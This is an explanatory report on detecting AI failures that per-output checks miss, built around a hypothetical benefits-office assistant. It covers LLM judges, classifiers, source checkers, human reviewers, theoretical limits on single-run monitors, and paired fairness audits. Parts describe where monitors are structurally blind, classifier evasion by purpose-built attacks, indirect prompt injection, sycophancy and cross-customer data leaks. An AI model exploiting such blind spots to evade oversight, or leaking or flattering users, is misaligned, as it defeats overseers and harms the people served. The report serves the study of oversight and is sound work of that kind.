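# AI failures that checking single outputs misses, and how to detect them

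## What output-level checks are and what they can see

AI systems produce text, filled-in forms, computer code and commands to other programs. Most of the systems in this report are built on large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text and generate new text piece by piece. An output-level check accepts or rejects one output by looking at that output, with or without the request that produced it and the documents that came with the request. Organisations that depend on AI systems usually check each output this way before anyone acts on it, and developers run the same sort of check on sample tasks before release. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls these checks graders, which can be programs, language models or people.

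Testing before release is not enough, because the same request can produce different outputs on different runs. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, gives this as one reason to keep measuring systems once they are in use.

In a hypothetical city benefits office, an AI assistant reads the documents an applicant uploads, looks up the rules and drafts a decision. An officer then signs the draft or sends it back. The office can use six kinds of check before a decision reaches the applicant, and the officer's review is one of them.

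### Checks that run as programs

Format validation takes the least compute. A program compares the draft with a schema, which lists the fields a record must contain and the type of value each may hold, and returns valid or invalid. It always catches a missing date or a word where the income figure belongs, but it doesn't check whether the income figure is right. Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026), in *The Structured Output Benchmark*, gave 21 models source material and asked for answers in a fixed schema. On text, the median model complied with the schema 97.5% of the time, while the best model got 83.0% of the individual values exactly right. Exact matching is strict ("United States" scores zero where the answer key has "American"), but even with credit for overlapping words, the highest score was 88.7%. In one of their examples, a meeting transcript gives a product's target age as 15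 to 35 and a model's record has 25 to 35, but a validator would accept either range.

*The Constraint Tax* (2026) found that asking a model to try again fixes broken syntax but not well-formed wrong answers. It also found that forcing small models to follow a schema shifted their errors from broken syntax to well-formed wrong answers.

When the output is code, unit tests run it on chosen inputs and pass it if the results match the expected ones. The benefits assistant might write a short script to add up an applicant's income, and unit tests would catch a script that crashes or that miscounts a case somebody thought of in advance. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens on the other cases. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote fixes for 500 real software issues, and 85.0% of them passed the hidden tests. A second language model, acting as an auditor, then searched for inputs on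 which a passing fix behaved differently from the known correct one. It found such inputs for nearly a third of the passing fixes, which left 58.2% of the 500 that passed both checks. Some of those differences may matter little in practice, but each comes with a runnable test that the correct fix passes and the model's fix fails.

Unlike a finite set of tests, a mathematical proof can cover every input, but it covers only the behaviour its specification mentions. When a model wrote its own specifications, about 56% of them passed an audit, and most of the rest left part of the required behaviour unconstrained.

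### Comparison with a source document

A source checker compares a claim from the draft with the document that should support it, and labels the claim supported or unsupported. It is good at catching wrong amounts or dates, swapped parties, and names the document never mentions.

Two numbers describe how well any such detector works: sensitivity, the share of faulty cases it flags, and the false-alarm rate, the share of sound cases it flags. Neither means much alone, since a detector that flags everything has perfect sensitivity but is useless because it also flags every sound case.

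*GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reports results on 29,320 claims with human labels. Two commercial models, each working alone, flagged about 67% of the unsupported claims and wrongly flagged about 11% of the supported ones. A three-model system that Hobbs and Hinson sell flagged 77% of the unsupported claims and wrongly flagged 18% of the supported ones. Its overall score on the benchmark matched those of the best published checkers. Hobbs and Hinson released the verdict on every claim, so anyone can recompute the result.

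Suppose the benefits assistant makes 1,000 claims and 50 of them lack support. A checker with the single-model rates flags about 33 of the 50, along with about 105 of the 950 sound claims. About three in four flags are false, and 17 unsupported claims go undetected. Hobbs and Hinson point out that false flags take up an expert's time and lead people to ignore the checker. The rates also vary a lot with the material. One of the single models caught only 21 of 57 unsupported claims when checking news articles paired with summaries that were several sentences long and mostly right, with one wrong detail. That sample is small, but a benefits decision with one wrong figure is similar to those summaries.

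The checker tests whether a source supports a sentence, not whether the sentence is true. Researchers call agreement with a given source faithfulness and agreement with the world factuality, a distinction that *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* (2026) takes from earlier survey work. A faithful sentence can be false if the source is out of date. The checker can also flag a true sentence as invented because it adds information that isn't in the source. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026), cutting this extra material out of the answers lowered the false-alarm rate from 52.9% to 23.2%.

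Output-level checks can also miss omissions. A checker that scores only the claims in a draft rewards the draft for making fewer of them. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (2026) found this when it ranked models with and without a requirement to cover the facts. For example, a draft refusing an application can score perfectly even if it leaves out the one exemption the applicant qualifies for.

### Classifiers and LLM judges

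A content classifier is a model that sorts material into categories and returns a label or a score. The office might use one to stop letters that contain insults or another applicant's medical details. Classifiers suit harms that are recognisable in the material itself. They can also screen actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test in which the classifier that screens commands in the company's coding tool blocked 937 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. This figure is the classifier's sensitivity; the test gives no false-alarm rate, because every planted command was dangerous. The classifier missed 12% of attacks that an outside firm had built to evade it, and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

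An LLM judge is a language model that grades or screens the output of another model. It takes the draft, a list of written criteria and usually the request, and returns a verdict on each criterion or an overall score. The benefits office could ask one whether the letter gives a reason for the refusal, cites a rule and explains how to appeal. Judges do well with criteria this concrete. In *SLR-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of software specifications, a single judge's verdict matched a human reviewer's on 89.9% of criteria, about as often as the two human reviewers matched each other (89.6%).

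Raw agreement can make a judge look better than it is. If 95 of 100 drafts are sound, a judge that passes every draft agrees with a perfect reviewer 95% of the time but catches none of the five flawed ones. Researchers therefore also report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. *SLR-Eval* reports a kappa of 0.74 between judge and human and 0.75 between the humans.

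Results elsewhere are more mixed. In the 13 healthcare studies that *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) compares, agreement with experts ranged from 66% to 96%, with a median of 83%. One judge in that review agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time. Agreement can depend even more on which people the judge is compared with. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one judge's scores for 1,600 summaries with two panels' ratings of the same summaries. The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.43 to 0.61 with the ratings of three experts and 0.03 to 0.07 with those of five crowdworkers.

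Agreement among several LLM judges is also poor evidence that they are right. On legal reasoning, *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) found that three LLM judges agreed with one another far more than three human annotators did, yet tracked the humans' average score only weakly. The humans agreed so little on that scale that their average is an unreliable standard too. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that different judge models often give the same wrong verdict.

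### The person who signs

The officer reads the draft, perhaps opens the file, and then approves, edits or rejects the draft. People are good at catching statements that contradict something they know first-hand. In a hospital trial, *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, one AI draft recorded a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed the error, and the one who left it in was the least experienced. This is a single case, but *For the record*, a review of AI-drafted clinical notes, cites larger-scale evidence that clinically significant errors fell from 63.6% to 7.8% when people edited notes made by speech recognition. The same review finds that omissions are harder to catch because reviewers have to notice something that is absent.

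People do much worse when the draft is fluent and the error is easy to miss. *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, from PCMed Project, summarises a simulation in which Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care physicians 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of them with errors. On average, the physicians missed two thirds of the faulty drafts. Anthropic planted one dangerous command in each of 1,053 paid testers' sessions, and the testers stopped 143 of them, or 13.6%. Its classifier screened the same commands. The testers were not working on their own projects, and the company was arguing for its classifier, so an engineer guarding a live system may well do better. But ordinary users of the tool approve 97% of the prompts it shows them. Most of those prompts are presumably harmless, but people approve so many that approval alone is weak evidence that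 anyone checked.

### A refusal that passes every check

Suppose the benefits assistant drafts this:

> Your application for the housing supplement has been refused. Your monthly income is 2,310, which is above the limit of 2,150 for a household of two (Rule 12). The evidence for this decision was your application form and your March payslip. You may appeal within 30 days.

Every field is present and has the right type. The income script passes its unit tests. The source checker finds 2,310 on the payslip, the household of two on the form and the limit in Rule 12. The classifier finds nothing offensive or private. The LLM judge confirms that the letter gives the reason, the rule and the route of appeal. The officer compares the payslip with the letter and signs.

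Early in the run, the assistant took the household size from last year's form and looked up the limit for two people. The applicant has since had a child and uploaded the birth certificate, so the correct limit is the one for three people, 2,600. The assistant's later steps followed correctly from the wrong household size. The source checker compared the draft with the documents the assistant had picked out, so it confirmed the mistake.

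A reader could find this error in the trace, the full record of one run, which would show the assistant choosing the wrong form. A trace includes the request, the retrieved text, the intermediate steps, the tool calls (the assistant's requests to other programs, such as the rules database) and the final output. Traces matter even when the answer is right because, as Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026) observe in *AI Assurance*, a system can reach a correct answer by a faulty process and fail on the next case. But if the assistant writes that it has approved a payment, only the payment system shows whether the money went out. Anthropic therefore distinguishes the outcome, the state of the world at the end of a run, from the trace.

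The mistaken refusal is also a silent failure, one during which every deployed check and metric still reads as normal. Nothing crashes, the judge's average score holds steady, and the officer's approval rate looks as it did last month. Badagi and colleagues at the consultancy Thoughtworks describe many AI failures as invisible to standard monitoring because the system returns a wrong response without raising an error. Whether a failure is silent depends as much on the checks in place as on the failure itself. A rule that compared the household size with the newest document in the file would have flagged this one.

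### Failures that need other evidence

Other faults could also leave a letter looking correct. Even with the household size right, the office might routinely ask applicants with familiar surnames for a second payslip and refuse the rest outright. One letter can't show whether applicants are treated equally, because that requires comparing decisions. An uploaded document might contain hidden text that tells the assistant which payslip to use. Refusals might have gradually increased since the supplier changed the model in spring. The officer might have stopped opening files after two hundred correct drafts. Somebody might also send thirty reasonable questions about the rules over a month and assemble the answers into a guide to making false claims, though no single answer would be harmful.

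Research on these failures is spread across separate fields, including computer security, statistics and the psychology of attention, with no standard taxonomy connecting them. After three workshops and a review of 87 papers, Rao and colleagues found that even a common terminology for monitoring deployed AI is only beginning to form. The table groups the failures by the evidence missing from a single output.

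| Failure | Evidence one output lacks | Kind of method that supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Normative failure: an accurate output within the stated rules that still wrongs someone | A standard of value, and a comparison case | Review against an explicit standard; paired tests, which run the same request twice with one feature changed |
| Indirect prompt injection: the system follows instructions hidden in material it reads | The origin of the instruction | Tracking where each piece of text came from; testing whether untrusted text changes what the system does |
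| Harm divided among harmless-looking outputs | The other sessions | Linking sessions and assessing them together |
| Drift: a change over time in the inputs, the model or the relation between them | History from a reference period | Statistical comparison over time; rerunning a fixed set of test cases |
| Declining vigilance: a reviewer detects fewer rare errors as time on the task grows | A measurement of the reviewer | Seeded errors, known mistakes planted in the reviewer's work |
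| Compounding error: later steps accept an early mistake as true and build on it | The earlier steps | Checks on each step in the trace |

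## Why one output is sometimes too little evidence

A patient reader could have found the error behind the mistaken refusal in its trace, but some failures leave no evidence in any single trace. Suppose the rules let the benefits assistant ask for a second payslip whenever the first looks unclear. It asks one applicant, the applicant doesn't reply in time, and the office refuses the claim. The refusal letter describes all of this accurately. But the office has treated the applicant unfairly if the assistant would have accepted the same payslip under a different surname. A reader can't tell that from the letter, or even from the full trace unless the assistant happened to record the surname as a reason.

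The reasoning behind this example goes as follows:

1. A check on one run bases its verdict on the record of that run. Identical records get identical verdicts, or the same chance of each verdict if the check involves randomness.
2. Some requirements concern the relation between runs. Equal treatment is one, because it requires applicants who differ only in surname to get the same response.
3. A system that meets such a requirement and a system that breaches it can produce the same record. A fair assistant might also have found this payslip unclear, whatever the name on it.
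4. On that record, the check gives both systems the same verdict. If it flags the record, it raises a false alarm about the fair system. If it passes the record, it misses the biased one.

This holds for programs, language models and people that receive only the one record. It doesn't hold for every question of fairness. Rule 12 fixes one income limit for each household size, so an office that applies it correctly to every file also applies it equally, and checking each decision against the rule is enough. The payslip request is different because the rules allow both asking and not asking.

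### Requirements that compare runs

Clarkson and Schneider (2010), in *Hyperproperties*, gave the distinction its standard mathematical form. They treat a system as the set of all traces it can produce. A trace property is a set of acceptable traces, and a system has the property if all its traces belong to that set. One of their examples is that a program may not write to the network after reading a file. A single trace in which the program does so proves a breach, and someone inspecting traces one at a time will recognise it.

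A hyperproperty is a set of acceptable systems, so whether a trace is acceptable can depend on the system's other traces. Equal treatment and noninterference are both hyperproperties. In its original form, noninterference requires that commands from users with a high security clearance have no effect on what users with a low clearance observe. To test it, you have to compare a run that includes those commands with one that leaves them out. The same requirement applies to AI agents that read untrusted text. A limit on the average response time over all runs is also a hyperproperty, because a slow run is acceptable if enough of the others are fast.

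An example from Clarkson and Schneider shows why inspecting runs one by one can't detect some leaks. One system holds a secret, either 0 or 1, and outputs 0, 1 or the secret, choosing unpredictably among the three. Its possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is, so it meets the requirement that they not depend on the secret. A second system always outputs the secret, which violates the requirement. But each of its runs is also a possible run of the first system, so a check on single runs that passes every run of the first system will also pass every run of the second.

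Hyperproperties differ in how many traces it takes to prove a breach. Clarkson and Schneider call a requirement k-safety if at most k traces are always enough. The file-and-network rule needs one trace. Equal treatment of similar people needs two, because a counterexample has to be a pair of similar people whom the system classifies differently, as Khedr and Shoukry (2022) point out in *CertiFair*. A paired test looks for such a pair. If a system stores a secret in ten pieces, proving that it has given away the whole secret can take ten traces, each of which reveals only one piece. No finite number of traces can prove a breach of a limit on average response time, because enough fast runs later would bring the average back down.

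These counts assume that a system responds the same way each time. Language models often don't, so two different responses to similar applicants might be due to chance. In that case, both single and repeated runs give only probabilistic evidence.

### How much a single output can reveal

One output can carry some evidence about a requirement without settling it. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, measures how much, using two quantities.

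Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of a failing system's outputs that a check blocks and the share of a sound system's outputs that it passes. A check that passes everything scores 50%, and so does a coin toss.

Total-variation distance, or TV, measures how differently the two systems behave. For any set of possible outputs, such as all refusals, the sound system and the failing system each have some probability of producing an output in that set. TV is the largest difference between these two probabilities over all such sets. It is 0 if each output is equally likely from both systems, and 1 if the systems never produce the same output.

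The balanced accuracy of any check on one trace is at most ½ + TV/2. The proof takes a few lines:

- Let s be the share of the sound system's outputs that the check passes, and f the share of the failing system's outputs that it passes.
- The check blocks the rest of the failing system's outputs, a share of 1 − f.
- Balanced accuracy is therefore ½ × (s + 1 − f), which equals ½ + ½ × (s − f).
- The outputs that the check passes form a set, and s and f are the probabilities that the two systems give to that set. TV is the largest such difference for any set, so s − f can't exceed TV.

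A check that uses randomness is a mixture of checks that don't, so it can't do better than the best of them. To reach the upper limit, a check has to pass exactly those outputs that the sound system produces more often than the failing one. Building such a check requires knowing how often each system produces each output, which people rarely know in practice. The inequality doesn't depend on Xu's experiments. Xu presents it as a classical result, and information theory courses teach it as Le Cam's identity, as in Mazumdar's *Lecture 9* (2016).

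Suppose a fair system would refuse 30% of a certain group of applicants, a biased system refuses 40% of them, and the letters are otherwise alike. The difference is 0.1 whether one looks at refusals or approvals, so TV is 0.1. No check on a single letter can score above 55%. One check that reaches this score flags every refusal: it blocks 40% of the biased system's letters and passes 70% of the fair system's, which averages 55%. No office would use it, because it flags three in ten letters from a perfectly fair system. (If the biased system also wrote to the group in a different tone, TV would be higher and one letter could reveal more.)

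Many letters together reveal much more. Suppose the office has a comparison group with equally strong applications, and it refuses 30% of them. A common standard for a statistical test is a 5% chance of reporting a gap when none exists (the significance level) and an 80% chance of detecting a gap of the stated size (the power). The number of decisions the office needs from each group is then about

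(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.6) ÷ 0.1² ≈ 353.

The values 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal-distribution values for the 5% and 80% standards. The middle bracket measures how much refusals vary by chance, and the divisor is the square of the gap. With about 350 decisions per group, or about 700 letters in total, the test has a balanced accuracy of 87.5%, the average of 80% and 95%. The letters are the same kind used in the single-letter check.

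Detecting a smaller gap takes far more data. If the biased system refused 35% of the group, the office would need about 1,370 decisions per group, because halving the gap roughly quadruples the number needed. Xu derives the same scaling for the number of repeated runs a monitor needs to detect a small difference in behaviour. Fairness audits also have to account for real differences between groups of applicants that affect their claims. Some of these audits run continuously. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) describes monitors that update an estimate of a system's bias after every observation.

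### How close language models came to the ceiling

Xu tested nine language models as monitors for an AI service that several customers share. A customer asks for a detail from their own record, the assistant states a value, and the monitor decides whether to release the answer. In the leak cases, the value belongs to another customer.

Xu could set TV exactly by choosing where the leaked value came from. In one version, both customers' values came from the same short list of interchangeable values, and a coin toss decided which customer got which. A leaked answer then looked just like a sound one, so TV was 0. At the other extreme, the leaked value was of the wrong kind, such as a blood group instead of a delivery address, and TV was 1.

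With TV at 0, all nine models scored about 50%, the best any monitor could do. With TV at 1, a 20-line program that checked whether the value was on the list for the requested detail scored 100%, while the nine models averaged 60.9% and the best reached 70%. Xu then added an instruction to check whether the value was of the right kind. Among the seven models tested both ways, the average rose from 58.9% to 83.8%. With TV at 0, the same instruction made almost no difference (50.3% without it, 49.2% with), as the bound implies.

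So the models missed much of the available evidence because nobody had told them what to look for. But the 60.9% figure probably understates how well current models would do. Xu names GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B, Mistral Small 3.2 and a DeepSeek chat model, all of which are well behind the best models of late 2026. Xu also limited the monitors to 40 tokens, or a few dozen words, when they had to give only a verdict, which left little room to reason. A newer model with more room might well notice a blood group in an address field without being told to look for one, although no model can beat 50% when TV is 0.

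More evidence can help in that case. Xu ran the same request again with different data in the other customer's account. If the stated value changes, the answer depended on the other customer's data. The table shows average balanced accuracy with and without a rule for what the monitor should compare.

| What the monitor received | No comparison rule | With a comparison rule |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 50.5% | 50.4% (the monitor imagined the second run) |
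| Two executed runs | 65.8% | 90.0% |
| One run and the customer's true stored value (six models) | 68.2% | 100% |

Imagining the second run didn't help because the models usually repeated the value they had already read. Their guesses matched the real second run 1.2% of the time, while random guesses from the list would have matched 25% of the time. An imagined run also adds no evidence about the system, so the limit for one run still applies.

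A monitor can sometimes construct a missing run instead of observing it. *Monitoring Hyperproperties over Observed and Constructed Traces* (Chalupa, Henzinger and Oliveira da Costa, 2025) works out when this is sound. For example, a monitor can compare the results of a database that handles many requests at once with those an ideal database would give if it handled them one at a time, because the specification determines the ideal results. Similarly, the benefits office can work out from Rule 12 which limit a household of three should get. But no rule describes what the office's assistant would have done with a different surname, so the office has to run the assistant again to find out.

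A second run doesn't always work equally well. Xu repeated the experiment on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with whatever view the user expresses. Two runs and a comparison rule gave an average of 83.9%, but individual monitors ranged from 50% to 100%. An organisation would therefore need to test its own monitor on each requirement.

Xu also had to correct an earlier version of the leak test, in which the leaked value was the larger or later one in 25 of 28 comparable pairs. Two LLM judges had nonetheless certified that no single answer in it revealed the leak. Fixing this pattern overturned three of Xu's findings.

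### Failures nobody could see and failures nobody looked for

Many failures go unnoticed simply because nobody set up the check that would have caught them, rather than because of a mathematical limit. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) covers both cases with one definition. A failure is silent, and a measurement is blind to it, if the measurement gives the same reading as it would for a sound system and no other deployed signal shows the difference.

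Bajaj calls the blindness structural if no use of the available signals could reveal the failure, so detecting it requires a new kind of evidence. The blindness is incidental if the signals could reveal the failure but nobody has set up a monitor that uses them. Fixing that takes only a monitor that people already know how to build. The office's blindness to the wrong household size was incidental, since the birth certificate was in the file.

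Whether a blind spot is structural or incidental depends on what evidence counts as available. The unequal payslip requests are a structural blind spot for a check that receives one letter, but an incidental one for an office that keeps all its decisions and never compares them. Bajaj's example of structural blindness has the same ambiguity. A mistake in a widely used library for training language models distorted the training while the usual measurements looked normal. No measurement taken during training would have shown the mistake, but a contributor found it by comparing the code with a published specification.

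Bajaj also collected 36 incidents from public sources, including court documents, regulatory filings, company reports and the press. Of these, 19 (53%) were silent, meaning that no alert fired and people found the problem through an audit, a manual review or a complaint. None of the four infrastructure failures, such as outages, was silent.

The 53% doesn't estimate how often AI failures are silent in general, because public sources overrepresent severe incidents and can't include failures that nobody discovered. Five of the 19 silent cases are failures of the evaluation system itself, which Bajaj classes as silent by definition. Without them, the count is 14 of 31, or 45%. Even if the 36 incidents were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the 53% would be about 37% to 68%.

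The labels are uncertain too. Bajaj assigned them alone. A second rater, whose own research the paper cites, agreed on all 20 cases in a subsample, but checked only the type of failure, not whether it was silent. The paper opens with *Mata v. Avianca*, a court case in which a lawyer filed citations that ChatGPT had invented, as an example of evaluation blindness, but its data list the case as "delayed" rather than "silent". The collection shows that serious failures sometimes get past every alert, but it can't show how common this is.

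### Would a stronger judge be enough?

When TV is above 0, a better language model judge can get closer to the ceiling than today's judges do, and it may pick up clues in the wording that a simple program would miss. But it can't raise the ceiling, because the proof doesn't depend on how the check reaches its verdict.

Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Local Allow, Global Deny*, study a class of requirements that compare two runs. They prove that a monitor that examines one run at a time and never raises a false alarm detects no breaches of these requirements. A breach is a difference between two runs, so each run complies when examined alone, and flagging it would be a false alarm. In their experiments, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each blocked 0 of 30 cases when they judged one run at a time, and all 30 when they received both runs together.

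A monitor that is allowed to raise false alarms can catch some breaches, as the check that flags every refusal does. The office could also try prevention, which Pandey and colleagues note their theorem doesn't cover. If the assistant never receives the applicant's name, the name can't influence the decision, although an address or place of birth elsewhere in the file might still suggest it.

### Does more context remove the problem?

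A critic might call the line between one run and several arbitrary, because a check that needs a second run can treat the pair as one record. Clarkson and Schneider prove that any k-safety requirement on a system is equivalent to an ordinary safety property of k copies of the system running together. Khedr and Shoukry apply this idea by joining two copies of a neural network into a single network that takes a pair of people as input. Standard verification software can then search for two similar people whom the original network classifies differently.

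So "one output" has no fixed meaning, but the argument depends only on the claim that a check can't use evidence it doesn't receive. Adding the second run works because it supplies the missing comparison, but somebody has to choose which run to compare and obtain it. More material from the same run may not help. When Xu lengthened the sessions from 2 to 64 turns with TV still at 0, monitors that received a single run stayed between 49.6% and 50.3%.

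The equivalence also covers only requirements for which some fixed number of traces can prove a breach, which excludes a limit on average response time. Xu shows that if a system responds unpredictably and both versions of the request can lead to the same responses, no finite number of runs can prove unequal behaviour with certainty, and more runs only make the conclusion more probable.

Keeping enough context also takes memory and computation. Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness*, propose monitors that raise an alarm when two similar past inputs led to dissimilar outputs, so the monitors have to store past inputs. Finkbeiner, Hahn and colleagues (2019), in *Monitoring Hyperproperties*, explain how these demands grow, a problem that also affects audits across many traces. The simplest monitor stores every run and compares each new run with all the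 earlier ones, so both memory and computation increase with every run. If every run must show the same value, the monitor can instead keep only the first run and compare each later one with it. If only runs with matching inputs must agree, the monitor has to keep the result for every distinct input. The benefits office would have to do this to confirm that matching applications get matching decisions.

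## Normative failures: correct outputs that wrong someone

Before the benefits office can compare matching applications, somebody has to decide which applications count as matching and which differences in treatment are unfair.

A normative failure is an output that is accurate and follows the stated rules but wrongs someone by a standard of value that the check does not include. The refusal based on last year's household size was a factual error, because the letter counted two people in a household of three. A letter that left out the right of appeal would break an explicit rule. The failure is normative if the assistant asks mostly applicants with certain surnames for a second payslip, even though each request may be accurate and permitted.

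The check applies only the stated rules. Many countries forbid officials to treat people differently because of their ethnicity, but a program that compares one letter with Rule 12 doesn't test for that. Anyone who reports a normative failure also has to name the person wronged and the standard violated, because otherwise every unwelcome decision would count as one.

Normative failures take three forms. The first is unequal treatment, which can be detected only by comparing cases. The second is flattery and dependence, which build up over many exchanges even though each reply may look harmless. In the third, reasonable people agree on the facts but disagree about whether the output wronged anyone.

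### A letter that is accurate, lawful and humiliating

Suppose the assistant drafts this:

> We have refused your application for the housing supplement. You lost your job because of your drinking, and Rule 19 excludes anyone dismissed for misconduct in the past 13 weeks. Your sister told us she will no longer have you in her home. You may appeal within 30 days.

Every statement in the letter is true, the details come from the applicant's own file, and the law lets the office include them. One way to judge the letter is to ask whether a kinder one could have done the same job. "Your employer dismissed you for misconduct on 3 March" gives the same reason under the same rule. The applicant doesn't need to read about the drinking or the sister's remark to understand or contest the decision. So the letter wrongs the applicant by the standard that a public office shouldn't demean people needlessly.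 *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework for human oversight, also lists degrading outcomes among the normative risks of AI, alongside unfair and discriminatory ones.

If the law required the office to state why the employer dismissed the applicant, any lawful letter would have to mention the drinking, and the complaint would be against the law rather than the draft. The applicant's feelings don't settle whether the letter wrongs them, because any refusal can humiliate, and someone used to contempt from officials may hardly notice it.

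This failure is visible in a single output. An LLM judge could catch it if its criteria included checking the letter for personal details that the decision doesn't depend on. Once the office adds that criterion, the same letter breaks an explicit rule, so the problem here was more or less that nobody had written the rule down. But writing a rule down isn't enough when applying it requires looking at other runs, or when people disagree about what the rule should be.

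### Paired tests

The benefits office could run a paired test for an effect of surnames as follows:

1. Take a varied set of past applications and remove the names.
2. Make two copies of each and give them surnames that people associate with different groups. Use many names per group, so that one odd name can't drive the result.
3. Check that the copies match in everything else.
4. Run each copy in a separate session. Also run some copies twice with the same name, to measure how much the answers vary by chance.
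5. Count the pairs in which only one copy led to a request for a second payslip, separately for each direction.
6. Test whether the two counts differ by more than chance would explain.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) used this design to study hiring in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*. They created pairs of fictitious applicants who were identical except that one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White name, and asked 14 models whether to invite each applicant to a phone interview. Each model judged 24,024 pairs. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, invited only the White-named applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black-named applicant in 443. It gave both applicants the same answer in the remaining pairs, so those pairs don't show which group it favours. The invitation rate was (953 − 443) ÷ 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points, higher for White-named applicants.

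McNemar's test, the standard one for such counts, asks how surprising the split would be if each direction were equally likely:

(|953 − 443| − 1)² ÷ (953 + 443) ≈ 186

This statistic would exceed 3.84 by chance only 5% of the time. The gap is also larger than the 1.6 points an earlier field experiment found among large US employers. The 13 models released since 2024 showed either no clear gap or a gap in favour of Black names, which reached 3.01 points for Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no clear gap by race or gender.

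An average gap near zero can hide unequal treatment of individuals. Changing the name changed Llama 3.1 8B's answer in 3,643 pairs, about 15% of the total. If those differences had split evenly between the two directions, the average gap would have been zero. An audit therefore needs to report both how many pairs differ and in which direction.

### What recent audits found

Results depend on which output the auditor measures. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, covering two genders and six ethnic groups, with the same work history, education and skills. Five models played a recruiter and a senior personnel expert. On average, every model in both roles estimated a higher salary for the male versions, by 0.98% to 2.82%, though the gap could favour either gender on an individual résumé. The lists of recommended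 jobs leaned only slightly towards management for men, so an audit of the lists alone would have found little gender difference.

Part of the salary gap came from wording. The male versions described a "technical" professional and the female versions an "understanding" one, because the researchers wanted to imitate how people often write about men and women. When both versions used the same descriptions, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models in the recruiter role, but in only one of four in the expert role. The models include GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, so the figures are weak evidence about the best current models.

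In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on hiring, lending and medical triage. They made 40,726 requests and changed only the names. After correcting for the number of comparisons, they found no difference in any of their 36 planned comparisons between groups.

Vohra and Ravikiran planted known disparities in the triage rankings to find out how small a bias their method could detect. The analysis estimated a planted disparity of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.10 as 0.08, but couldn't distinguish the smaller estimate from zero. For hiring, extra data ruled out a ranking penalty for Black names of more than about a twentieth of a position in a list of four. The lending and triage data couldn't rule out larger penalties.

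The experiment also showed that a tie between otherwise identical profiles is weak evidence of fairness. When four copies of a profile differed only in the name, or only in a hobby or neighbourhood, the models ranked them equal every time. But when asked in a separate session what such a request had been for, the models said it was a fairness or bias test 89% of the time, compared with 2% for lists that mixed stronger and weaker candidates. The instructions also allowed ties, and an equal ranking was the obvious answer.

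The order of candidates and the assignment of names to applications also affect the results. Being listed first helped a candidate at least about as much as any demographic difference did. In one subset of the data, Black names appeared to score 0.32 points lower, but those names happened to be on weaker applications. Comparing scores for the same applications reduced the difference to 0.01.

*FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) had earlier found larger effects of format. Fourteen models judged 600 requests for charitable help. They favoured minority claimants when rating requests one at a time, but penalised some minority groups when ranking requests side by side. When they divided $10,000 among claimants, racial gaps were $36 if the requests differed only in the names and $121 if they also differed in other ways. Vohra and Ravikiran did not find this reversal in hiring, lending or triage. On Lukk's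 own materials, their estimates were in the same direction as his but too uncertain to confirm the reversal.

*Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (Kearney, Binns and Gal, 2025) is the study closest to the benefits office case. The researchers placed real conversations from 1,396 people before a question about eligibility for a US government benefit. The question contained every relevant fact and used the same words for everyone. Llama 3 and Qwen3 were less likely to tell women and non-binary people than men that they qualified, although gender had no bearing on the answer.

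A test that only swaps surnames would miss such an effect, because the cue is in what people write and how they write it. But the conversations also differed in subject, and some users may have stated their gender outright. The study therefore shows that answers varied with the user's identity, but not which cue was responsible. Names are also an imperfect signal, because they suggest class and nationality too.

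The evidence suggests that names have small or undetectable effects on current models in the tasks researchers have tested. These results may not hold for a particular office's assistant, which has its own instructions, documents and applicants.

### Error rates by group

A paired test shows whether a feature changes the response. It can't show that the assistant reads one group's documents less accurately, for instance because many people in that group are paid in cash and have irregular payslips. To detect that, the office has to compare error rates between groups on real cases.

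An audit would draw a random sample of benefit decisions, have experienced officers establish the correct outcome for each, and split the results by group. For each group, it would then calculate the share of entitled people who were refused and the share of people not entitled who were approved.

An overall error rate can hide a serious problem in a small group because that group contributes little to the total. If the assistant wrongly refuses 3% of 900 eligible applicants in a large group and 20% of 100 in a small one, the combined rate is 4.7%, although the small group's error rate is almost seven times the large group's.

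The sample has to include approvals and refusals that nobody challenged, because challenged cases aren't typical. The office also needs to know each person's group, which it may not be allowed or want to record. Small groups yield few cases, and detecting even a ten-percentage-point gap in refusal rates takes about 350 decisions per group. Gaube and colleagues assign this work to a separate layer of oversight that examines results over days or weeks.

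### Fairness monitors that run during use

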